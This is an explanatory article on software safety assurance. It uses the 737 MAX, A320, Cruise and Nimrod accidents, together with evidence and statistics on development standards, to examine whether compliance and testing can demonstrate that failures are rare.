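> We have met all the objectives of DO-178C Level A. This justifies confidence, to the degree that Level A demands, that the brake controller's software meets the system requirements allocated to it. The software therefore performs its intended function at the level of safety that the airworthiness regulations define as acceptable, if four conditions hold. First, those requirements, together with any derived requirements, must be valid and sufficient to define the intended function and ensure that level of safety. Second, the system safety assessment must have been right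 to assign Level A. Third, our records must be accurate and complete, and describe the version of the software installed on the aircraft. Fourth, the aircraft must operate in the environment for which we developed the software. We do not claim a failure rate for the software on the basis of its level.

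## How can a compliant system that works as designed cause an accident?

Investigators have documented several accidents in which a system did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in the circumstances. Most also involved human error or poor maintenance, and in some the claim of compliance was doubtful.

### What Boeing built MCAS to do

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

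Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reported a high angle of attack during manual flight, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing wanted the handling to stay consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

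Boeing also needed MCAS to comply with the rules. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explains that without MCAS the aircraft risked failing the FAA's high-speed handling requirements. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds too.

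The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes two of Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS. The system was not to have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" or interfere with recovery from a dive.

### One sensor

Each 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight or a normal climb. Comparing the two readings would have shown that something was wrong. In 2015, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

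Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "hazardous", the same category as loss of all wheel braking on the S18. The limit for such failures is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noticed that Boeing's safety assessment reached this figure with the help of a discount. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, to reflect how seldom the aircraft would be in a certain range of flight conditions. With that discount, the failure itself could happen as often as once in 10,000 hours:

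10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers objected that this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests. The multiplication is valid only if the failure is not hazardous in other conditions, but both aircraft that crashed were climbing after an ordinary take-off.

### Four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction. It assumed that they would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

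4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who wait one second to represent recognition and three to represent reaction. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, but an airline pilot on a routine flight does not. The three-second figure dates to at least the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance, but it found a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they were expecting the event.

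Boeing's own simulator sessions in 2012 had produced evidence against the assumption. One Boeing pilot responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The version of MCAS that entered service could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, the maximum for a single activation, within ten seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the ten-second result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. It found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to do so.

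In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds, which gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. A few hours after the approval, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing was now relying on pilots to correct an MCAS malfunction, although most of them did not know the system existed.

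Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests did not include the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power.

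A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond, and the aircraft stayed in service. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed. By then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying fast, which made the wheel for moving it by hand too stiff to turn far enough. The crew restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

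Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA's (2021) review of Boeing's redesign listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

### Was the 737 MAX compliant?

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance" in the development of MCAS. In a draft review dated February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash, FAA staff also found none. Michael Teal, the aircraft's former chief project engineer, treated a claim about process as proof of an outcome when he told congressional investigators that the aircraft had been "determined as safe" because Boeing had defined, delivered and certified it.

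Boeing later argued that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which had turned out to be inaccurate. This is a reasonable defence of adopting the four-second figure, which came from FAA guidance, but a poor one for continuing to use it after one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in a report that two deadly crashes of a "compliant airplane" were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more restrained. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, who had sat on the NTSB's board during the Williston investigation, wrote that rules are less likely to cover every scenario as systems become more complex. To the extent that they don't, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard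 does not necessarily ensure safety".

Hart also credited certification with a major role in a very good safety record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. The two positions are compatible because one unsafe but compliant aircraft disproves the claim that every compliant aircraft is safe, but is weak evidence about how often compliant aircraft are unsafe.

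The 737 MAX also may not have been fully compliant. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for certifying a new version of an existing aircraft, but it could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance with a rule on autopilots. It also found "numerous instances" in which Boeing's development process fell short of ARP4754A, the guidance on developing aircraft systems that Boeing had chosen to follow. On more than 80% of the fleet, an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work, so those aircraft did not match the design that the FAA had approved.

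### Where Boeing's argument broke

Boeing designed MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, so a design-intent claim saying this was true. The software also met its detailed specification, which required it to push the nose down when the sensor reported a high angle of attack. But in both crashes MCAS violated Boeing's broader requirement that it not interfere with the pilots. Meeting the detailed specification ensured that MCAS met the broader requirement only if the sensor was accurate or the pilots reacted quickly.

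The outcome claim, that an unintended activation would be hazardous at worst and occur less than once in ten million flight hours, was almost certainly false. The fleet had flown fewer than two million hours by March 2019. Even over two million hours, a rate of one in ten million gives an expected 0.2 failures and a less than 2% chance of two or more. The two failures that occurred were also worse than hazardous, since each destroyed the aircraft.

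These errors were in the system safety assessment, so a team could have followed DO-178C perfectly when writing the MCAS software without finding them.

### Airbus A320s that could not stop

After touchdown, pilots slow an airliner with reverse thrust from the engines and with spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent deployment in flight, the Airbus A320's software blocks both until it has evidence that the aircraft is landing.

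On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and banked to the right. But the wind was behind them, which increased their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later.

The software allowed reverse thrust only when there was enough weight on both main landing legs. It allowed the spoilers to rise if there was weight on both legs or if the wheels were spinning fast enough. With the left leg in the air and the right wheels sliding on water, neither condition was met. The aircraft had passed more than half of the 2,800-metre runway before its spoilers and reversers began to work. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

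Poland's investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's ability to use the brakes, and that the manual gave too little information about how much the landing distance could increase.

At São Paulo on 17 July 2007, a TAM A320 landed on a short, wet runway without grooves to drain the water. The thrust reverser on its right engine was out of service, which the rules allowed. The flight recorder showed that the left engine's lever was in reverse but the right engine's was still set for climbing. That setting normally means the pilots want to keep flying, so the software kept the spoilers down and did not apply the automatic brakes. With the right engine still pushing it forward, the aircraft crossed a road and hit a building, killing all 187 people on board and 12 on the ground.

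Brazil's investigators could not rule out a fault that had misreported the lever's position, but they thought it more likely that a pilot had left the lever in the wrong position. They also criticised the crew's training, the airline's management, the state of the runway and the regulator. Airbus had developed a clearer warning for a misplaced lever, but airlines didn't have to install it.

In both accidents, the software appears to have met its requirements, and the design-intent claim was true, since engineers designed the logic to prevent spoilers and reversers from operating in flight. But inferring a safe landing from those facts required assuming that any aircraft that had landed would produce the expected signals. The landing gear at Warsaw and the levers at São Paulo did not produce them.

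These accidents are much weaker evidence against an outcome claim than the 737 MAX crashes are. The A320 fleet had made tens of millions of landings by 2007, so a claim that such overruns are very rare could still be true after two of them. The requirement also involved a trade-off, because software that deploys the spoilers more readily on the ground may be more likely to deploy them in the air.

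### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph, before stopping with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

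The car moved because Cruise had programmed it to pull over after certain collisions. Pulling over is usually safer after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained about Cruise cars stopping in traffic lanes.

Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed the event for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned. The car's software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by leaving the traffic lane. One camera had a view of the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

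Cruise could truthfully have said that it designed the manoeuvre to reduce risk and that it held the permits California required. Neither fact protected the woman under the car, because the manoeuvre was safe only if the software detected where she was. Cruise's software had misclassified the collision, whereas the A320's software applied its rules to mostly accurate signals. A test that started from a correctly classified side impact would have shown the car pulling over as Cruise intended.

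Cruise made an outcome claim when it recalled the software on 950 cars that November. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The new software would keep the car still in such cases. Even at the higher rate, these collisions would be rare, so a single accident could not show that the estimate was wrong, but it did show that the hazard existed.

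Cruise's compliance also failed after the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said one reason was that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### The Nimrod and its thirty safe years

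The British military came close to judging the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been in service since 1969, only by its record. The failures above might suggest that engineers should do the same with other systems and ignore intentions and procedures.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling from a tanker aircraft. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank or leaked from a pipe joint and reached a very hot air duct in a compartment the crew could not get to. The duct was part of the original design, but engineers had added a second hot-air system to it in the late 1970s. They had also fitted the aircraft for in-flight refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War.

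BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

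Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete. The safety case rated a fire in the compartment where this one probably began as improbable. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which should have prompted a reassessment.

The claim that the Nimrod had a safety case, as the regulations required, was true only in that the document existed. Nobody had finished the analysis that would have made it useful. The underlying belief that the aircraft was safe was an outcome claim, and the evidence for it was used carelessly. Flights before 1982 could provide no evidence about fuel that escaped during air-to-air refuelling. Later flights provided some, but the aircraft were ageing, and operations over Afghanistan required them to refuel in flight more often. Daniels and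 Tudor give a similar example, in which a small change in operating conditions between the Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 rockets had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

A more careful argument would have counted only flights with in-flight refuelling and treated each fuel leak and ruptured duct as a warning, even though nobody was hurt. Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry replace its safety cases with shorter "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for what might go wrong.

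## Do stricter development processes produce safer software?

The 737 MAX crashes show that compliance doesn't rule out disasters, but it might still make them rarer. If so, a process-compliance claim can support an outcome claim.

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both require more work on software that could do more damage. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, states the underlying assumption that software developed to a higher level will be "less prone to critical failures".

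Habli and colleagues quote two engineers who questioned whether stricter development processes produce safer software. Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes for each level of IEC 61508 came from value judgements, and that a team could follow them carefully without achieving the level's failure rate. McDermid wrote in 2001 that the evidence did not support the idea that higher levels give lower failure rates, but accepted that this assessment was not conclusive.

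McDermid's doubt is more damaging because, if a SIL 4 process produces software no safer than a SIL 1 process does, the extra work achieves nothing. A SIL 4 process that missed its target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours could still produce much safer software than a SIL 1 process. Even if both engineers are right, following a standard could still be better than following none.

There is little data on whether stricter development processes produce safer software. Weaver and colleagues explain that software failures are hard to detect in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low. *Software SILs*, an article in the SCSC Newsletter, says that a link between process and failure rate can at best hold on average.

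### Static analysis of military aircraft software

The most cited evidence against the assumption comes from Andy German, whose group at QinetiQ advised the UK Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. German's 2003 article in the defence software journal CrossTalk reported results from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Some forms of static analysis cover every path through a piece of code, while a test covers only the chosen inputs.

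The systems included flight controls, engine controls, fuel management, warning systems and anti-skid brakes. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. German gave these rates of anomalies per thousand lines:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | not given | 20 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
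| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada that suits mathematical analysis. The best results for C and Ada came from automatically generated code.

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. An average Ada program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, and about 25 of them could affect safety if that share held for every language.

German found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B code, and concluded that developers should use static analysis as well as testing, because even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies. Thomas (2003) went further in a set of conference slides, *Issues in Safety Assurance*, using an earlier publication of the data to argue that "Higher SIL practices did not affect the defect rates" and that engineers should abandon integrity levels. Thomas also listed some of the safety anomalies, in which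 programs failed to send warnings, displayed misleading data or did not disengage when they should have.

Even if German's figures are right, they test the assumption only narrowly. Level A adds little to Level B apart from a stricter measure of test coverage and more independent checking, so both could be far better than Level D. Anomaly rates also don't measure how often software fails, because a mistake might be triggered on every landing or never in flight.

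### Had the software finished verification?

Dewi Daniels, who co-wrote the paper on software reliability discussed earlier, led one of the teams that did the analysis. According to Daniels, the aircraft was the Lockheed C-130J Hercules, a military transport, and the work took place in about 1996. Lloyd's Register, where Daniels worked, analysed about half the software, and Aerosystems analysed the rest.

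In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Daniels (2019) objected that most of this software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The analysts worked in parallel with the developers because the schedule was tight. They also recorded about seven categories of anomaly, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

Daniels personally analysed the C program with the highest anomaly rate in German's table, 500 per thousand lines. Its code didn't match its design, and its design didn't match its requirements. Daniels later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The certification process kept the program off the aircraft. An engineer acting for the FAA rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement.

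If Daniels is right about the timing, the comparison between levels is very weak evidence, because there is little reason to expect Level A code to contain fewer mistakes before anyone has done the extra verification.

Thomas replied that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, German's article was "grossly misleading" and had "certainly misled" him.

Daniels was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and acknowledged that some of the software might have completed verification. An abstract by Granville and Harrison (1998) offers limited support. It describes the assessment when Britain had not yet taken delivery of the aircraft, but doesn't establish which programs had finished verification.

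Praxis Critical Systems, the company that sold SPARK, gave a different account. It wrote in its brochure *SPARK* that Aerosystems did its analysis after the aircraft had been certified, and found "significant, safety-critical errors" in code that had already met Level A. Praxis also reported no statistically significant difference between Levels A and B. It had a commercial interest in showing that ordinary certification misses errors, and it reported larger differences between languages than German did. In the brochure, SPARK has a tenth of Ada's error rate, and Ada has a tenth of C's. In German's table, SPARK has about a sixth of Ada's average rate, and Ada's average is somewhere between roughly equal to C's and a seventh of it.

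The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Aerosystems could have analysed some certified programs while Lloyd's Register was analysing unfinished ones. Errors in certified Level A code would show that Level A doesn't remove every dangerous mistake. But somebody would need to compare finished programs at both levels to show that Level A removes no more than Level B, and it isn't clear that anyone did.

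Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, accepts German's ranking of SPARK, Ada and C but points out that there was only one SPARK program. Its developers had also written its requirements in precise mathematical tables, so this one program can't show how much of its low anomaly rate came from the language. Suppliers also varied widely, and the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program. Daniels was not an opponent of SPARK, having helped to develop its analysis tool and later worked for Praxis.

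### What the airliner record leaves out

Defenders of DO-178C can point to far more experience than one military aircraft provides. Daniels and Tudor note that 27,012 commercial jets were in service worldwide when they wrote, and that in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software that was developed under DO-178B or DO-178C and failed to implement its requirements correctly. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.) They conclude that meeting the standard's objectives has been enough to deal with the software aspects of certification.

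The wording of this claim excludes a good deal:

- "Hull loss" excludes accidents that injure people but leave the aircraft repairable, as well as failures that the crew managed to deal with. Daniels and Tudor say that software has contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets.
- "In passenger service" excludes cargo, military and test flights.
- "Ascribed" makes the count depend on investigators recognising a software failure, which Weaver and colleagues consider difficult.
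- "Failing to implement its requirements" excludes the two 737 MAX crashes and the A320 overruns at Warsaw and São Paulo. Daniels and Tudor discuss all four and blame the requirements.

The exclusion of faulty requirements matters most, since 547 people died in those four accidents. It is fair if the aim is to judge how well DO-178C does its own task of establishing correctness. But an estimate of how often software contributes to crashes has to include those accidents. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that requirements remain the weak point.

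It also isn't always clear whether software has met its requirements. Daniels and Tudor count MCAS as correct because it met its detailed specification, although it violated one of Boeing's broader requirements. Investigators can often trace a failure to a missing or mistaken requirement, and the more often they do, the better the record of correct implementation will look.

Still, the record is good evidence that software meeting DO-178B does not regularly contain coding mistakes capable of destroying an airliner in ordinary service. If it did, investigators would probably have found a case by now.

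The safety record of software developed under DO-178B is weak evidence that the standard made the software safe. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, call this argument from history unconvincing because something else, such as the developers' care and attention, might produce both compliance and safety. Several engineers at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

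Conservative design could also explain part of the record. Aircraft have backup systems and trained crews, so a software failure seldom destroys one. If the S18's controller failed to apply the brakes on a long, dry runway, the pilots might stop with reverse thrust, and the failure would not appear in a count of hull losses. Manufacturers also tend to have decades of experience and reuse designs that have worked before. Some jets in the fleet are of types that predate DO-178B. The A320 entered service in 1988, four years before the standard.

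These explanations are compatible, and DO-178B may have contributed to some of the other causes, for example by making it hard for inexperienced firms to enter the market. But there is no group of similar airliners whose makers ignored the standard, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of the other causes.

### Railway signalling at SIL 4

Railway data allow a more direct check of the failure rate associated with a safety integrity level (SIL). *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) estimated the failure rate of signalling equipment developed to SIL 4, including onboard train computers and four makes of interlocking, the system that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes.

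From published sales figures, Short estimated that this equipment had run for 710 million hours. Short knew of no accident that it had caused, but a rate of zero would be too optimistic, so the calculation assumes one:

1 ÷ (7.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment hour.

However, SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, most of which don't cause an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Short found almost no public data on such failures, so he used a ratio from a different problem, trains passing red signals. In Britain, about one in 500 of the potentially dangerous cases led to an accident. Assuming between 100 and 1,000 dangerous failures for each accident, Short estimated the failure rate at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the range for SIL 2.

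The available data are too sparse to show whether the equipment meets its target or performs two levels below its grade. Short assumed an accident that never happened and left out many types of equipment for lack of data. With plausible guesses for some of the missing types, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁸, the upper limit for SIL 4.

Short looked only at SIL 4, so the estimate can't show whether SIL 4 equipment is safer than SIL 2 equipment. Short also counted some interlockings that were older than the European railway standards, on the grounds that those standards "merely codified the good practice" of earlier engineers. That is reasonable for judging the practice, but if engineers already worked this way before the standards existed, the record of those interlockings can't show what the standards added.

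### Ways to test a standard

Researchers have to define what it means for a standard to work before they can test whether it does. Graydon and Holloway report several proposals from their workshop. A standard might limit how uncertain people should be about a system's safety, or prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents. It might also keep incompetent firms out, or give officials the power to insist on changes. The FAA representative's rejection of the C-130J supplier's program is an example of the last two. In that case, certification seems to have improved safety without making the supplier's code better.

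The most direct test is to compare accident or defect rates under different standards or levels. Accidents may be too rare to compare, and the systems may differ in ways unrelated to the standard.

Researchers can test the parts of a standard separately. For example, they might plant mistakes in a program and count how many the reviewers find. Such an experiment can show cause and effect because the researchers control everything else. But recruiting enough professional engineers is hard, and a technique may work only in combination with others.

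Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment of this type that Warwick University's manufacturing group ran in 2018. The organisers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six functions for cars. Three people looked for them independently, one by ordinary review, another with a commercial checking tool and a third with a tool based on mathematical proof. All three found all 48 errors. The proof tool also revealed an error that nobody had planted, and it was 60% to 80% faster. Tudor's company made the proof tool, so independent replication would be valuable. The result supports a claim about speed much better than one about safety, because when every method finds every planted error, the experiment can't show which is the most thorough.

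Researchers could also test a condition that a standard must meet to work, such as whether different assessors interpret the same requirement in the same way. If they don't, compliance means different things on different projects. But a standard that assessors interpret consistently might still fail for some other reason.

### Certified workplaces and injuries

The best evidence that a process standard can change outcomes comes from outside software. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. It required companies to adopt certain procedures but did not set a maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

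The research found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. This is the same self-selection problem seen with experienced manufacturers in aviation. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reports that each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability that a company would adopt the standard in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36%.

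To deal with this, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 10 cases a year, and the uncertified group falls to 9 while the certified group falls to 7.2. Without certification, the certified group would presumably have fallen to 9 as well, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.8 cases, or 20%.

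Their actual estimate was also 20% for all injuries and illnesses, but 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

Matching can account only for differences that appear in the data. If a new manager decided both to seek certification and to replace dangerous machines, the estimated effect of certification could include the effect of replacing the machines. Employers also report the injuries themselves, and certification might change what they record. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, overstated the evidence when it wrote that the research "eliminates all doubt" about the value of these standards. Research on certified companies in Spain and Iran has found a weaker link between certification and accident rates, or none.

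*Enhancing OSH Performance*, a newer study of ISO 45001, compares data from 100 organisations and reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths at the certified ones. However, a simple comparison can't separate the effect of certification from the tendency of safer organisations to seek it.

The American result makes it harder to dismiss process standards as paperwork, but it doesn't transfer directly to software, because reducing falls and strains in a factory is very different from finding a rare mistake in a flight control program. The study also compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones, so it is evidence about whether to follow a standard at all, not about whether a stricter level is better.

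### A comparison that could settle it

In an ideal experiment, researchers would give many teams the same requirements and randomly assign each team to work to Level A or to Level C or D. They would then run the finished programs under the same realistic conditions and count dangerous failures. Random assignment would make the best teams no more likely than others to work at the strictest level. The experiment would be enormously expensive for flight controls but might be feasible with small programs.

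Existing aircraft could provide a cheaper comparison. The same function might need Level A software on an aircraft without a backup but only Level C on an aircraft with one. Researchers could compare the two programs, ideally from the same supplier, after allowing for differences in size and use. To avoid the problems with the C-130J data, they would include only software that had finished verification and count only defects that affect safety. The people judging the defects would not know each program's level.

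Researchers would need many failures to detect whether a stricter development process makes software safer. Suppose two groups of aircraft fly the same number of hours, and the stricter process halves the rate of dangerous failures. If failures occur independently, researchers need about 70 in total, roughly 46 in one group and 23 in the other, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the worse group has one dangerous failure per ten million flight hours, each group has to fly about 460 million hours. The failures would also have to come from many different programs, because a single mistake in a widely used program could account for most of them.

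Researchers would therefore do better to count the less serious software faults, which are more common, and then show that their number rises and falls with the number of dangerous ones. Manufacturers and airlines hold much of the necessary data. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect it, remove the companies' names and pass it on to researchers.

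## How much can testing and process evidence prove about rare failures?

Regulators have to approve software before anyone can count its failures in service. DO-178B treats no available method of estimating very small failure probabilities as trustworthy, so it gives developers objectives to meet instead. Many other safety standards rely on the development process for the same reason, according to Habli and colleagues.

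Littlewood and Strigini (1993) criticised this position in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In their paraphrase, regulators require a very low probability of failure, cannot prove that software achieves it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later acknowledged that some people had called this paraphrase a caricature.

Regulators could not easily have relaxed the requirement instead. Even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

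### Testing without a failure

The most direct way to show that failures are rare is to run the system many times in realistic conditions and see none. Suppose it fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a system with failure probability *p* would complete it with a chance of only 1 − *C*:

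(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001 and *C* = 0.99, this is

ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4.605 / 0.0010005 ≈ 4,603 demands.

The 99% means that a system that fails once in a thousand demands would pass the test only 1% of the time. How sure someone should be about the system being tested also depends on what they believed beforehand. But someone who initially thought every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely would need almost the same number of demands to be 99% sure that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

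If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*). Showing with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below λ therefore takes *t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours and 99% confidence, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. At the same confidence, the S18's manufacturer would need about 9.2 million test landings without a loss of braking to show that braking is lost less than once in two million landings.

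If the system fails during the test and engineers fix the fault, they generally have to restart the test, because the repaired program is a different program and the repair may have introduced a worse fault.

### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies this rule to software that already exists and has a record of use. It is guidance rather than a requirement. These figures come from the copy in Daniels and Tudor:

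| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure (99% confidence) | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure (99% confidence) | Hours without failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million | 30 million |
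| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 3 million |

The 460,000 hours for SIL 1 appears to be a misprint for 4.6 million, since higher confidence cannot require fewer hours.

Annex D uses the stricter end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the looser end, so its figures are ten times smaller. For SIL 4 at 99% confidence, it gives 460 million hours, which is enough to show that software belongs in the SIL 4 range but not that it reaches the lowest failure rate in that range.

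For software, IEC 61508 recommends development methods rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate these rates. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which someone has demonstrated such a rate to an assessor's satisfaction. According to Habli and colleagues, testing before release can generally show a failure rate of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 hours, which does not even reach SIL 1.

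### Why a billion hours is out of reach

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing. If engineers tested ten copies at once, they would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. (Habli and colleagues quote the 114,155 years for a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but Butler and Finelli's rate is ten times lower.)

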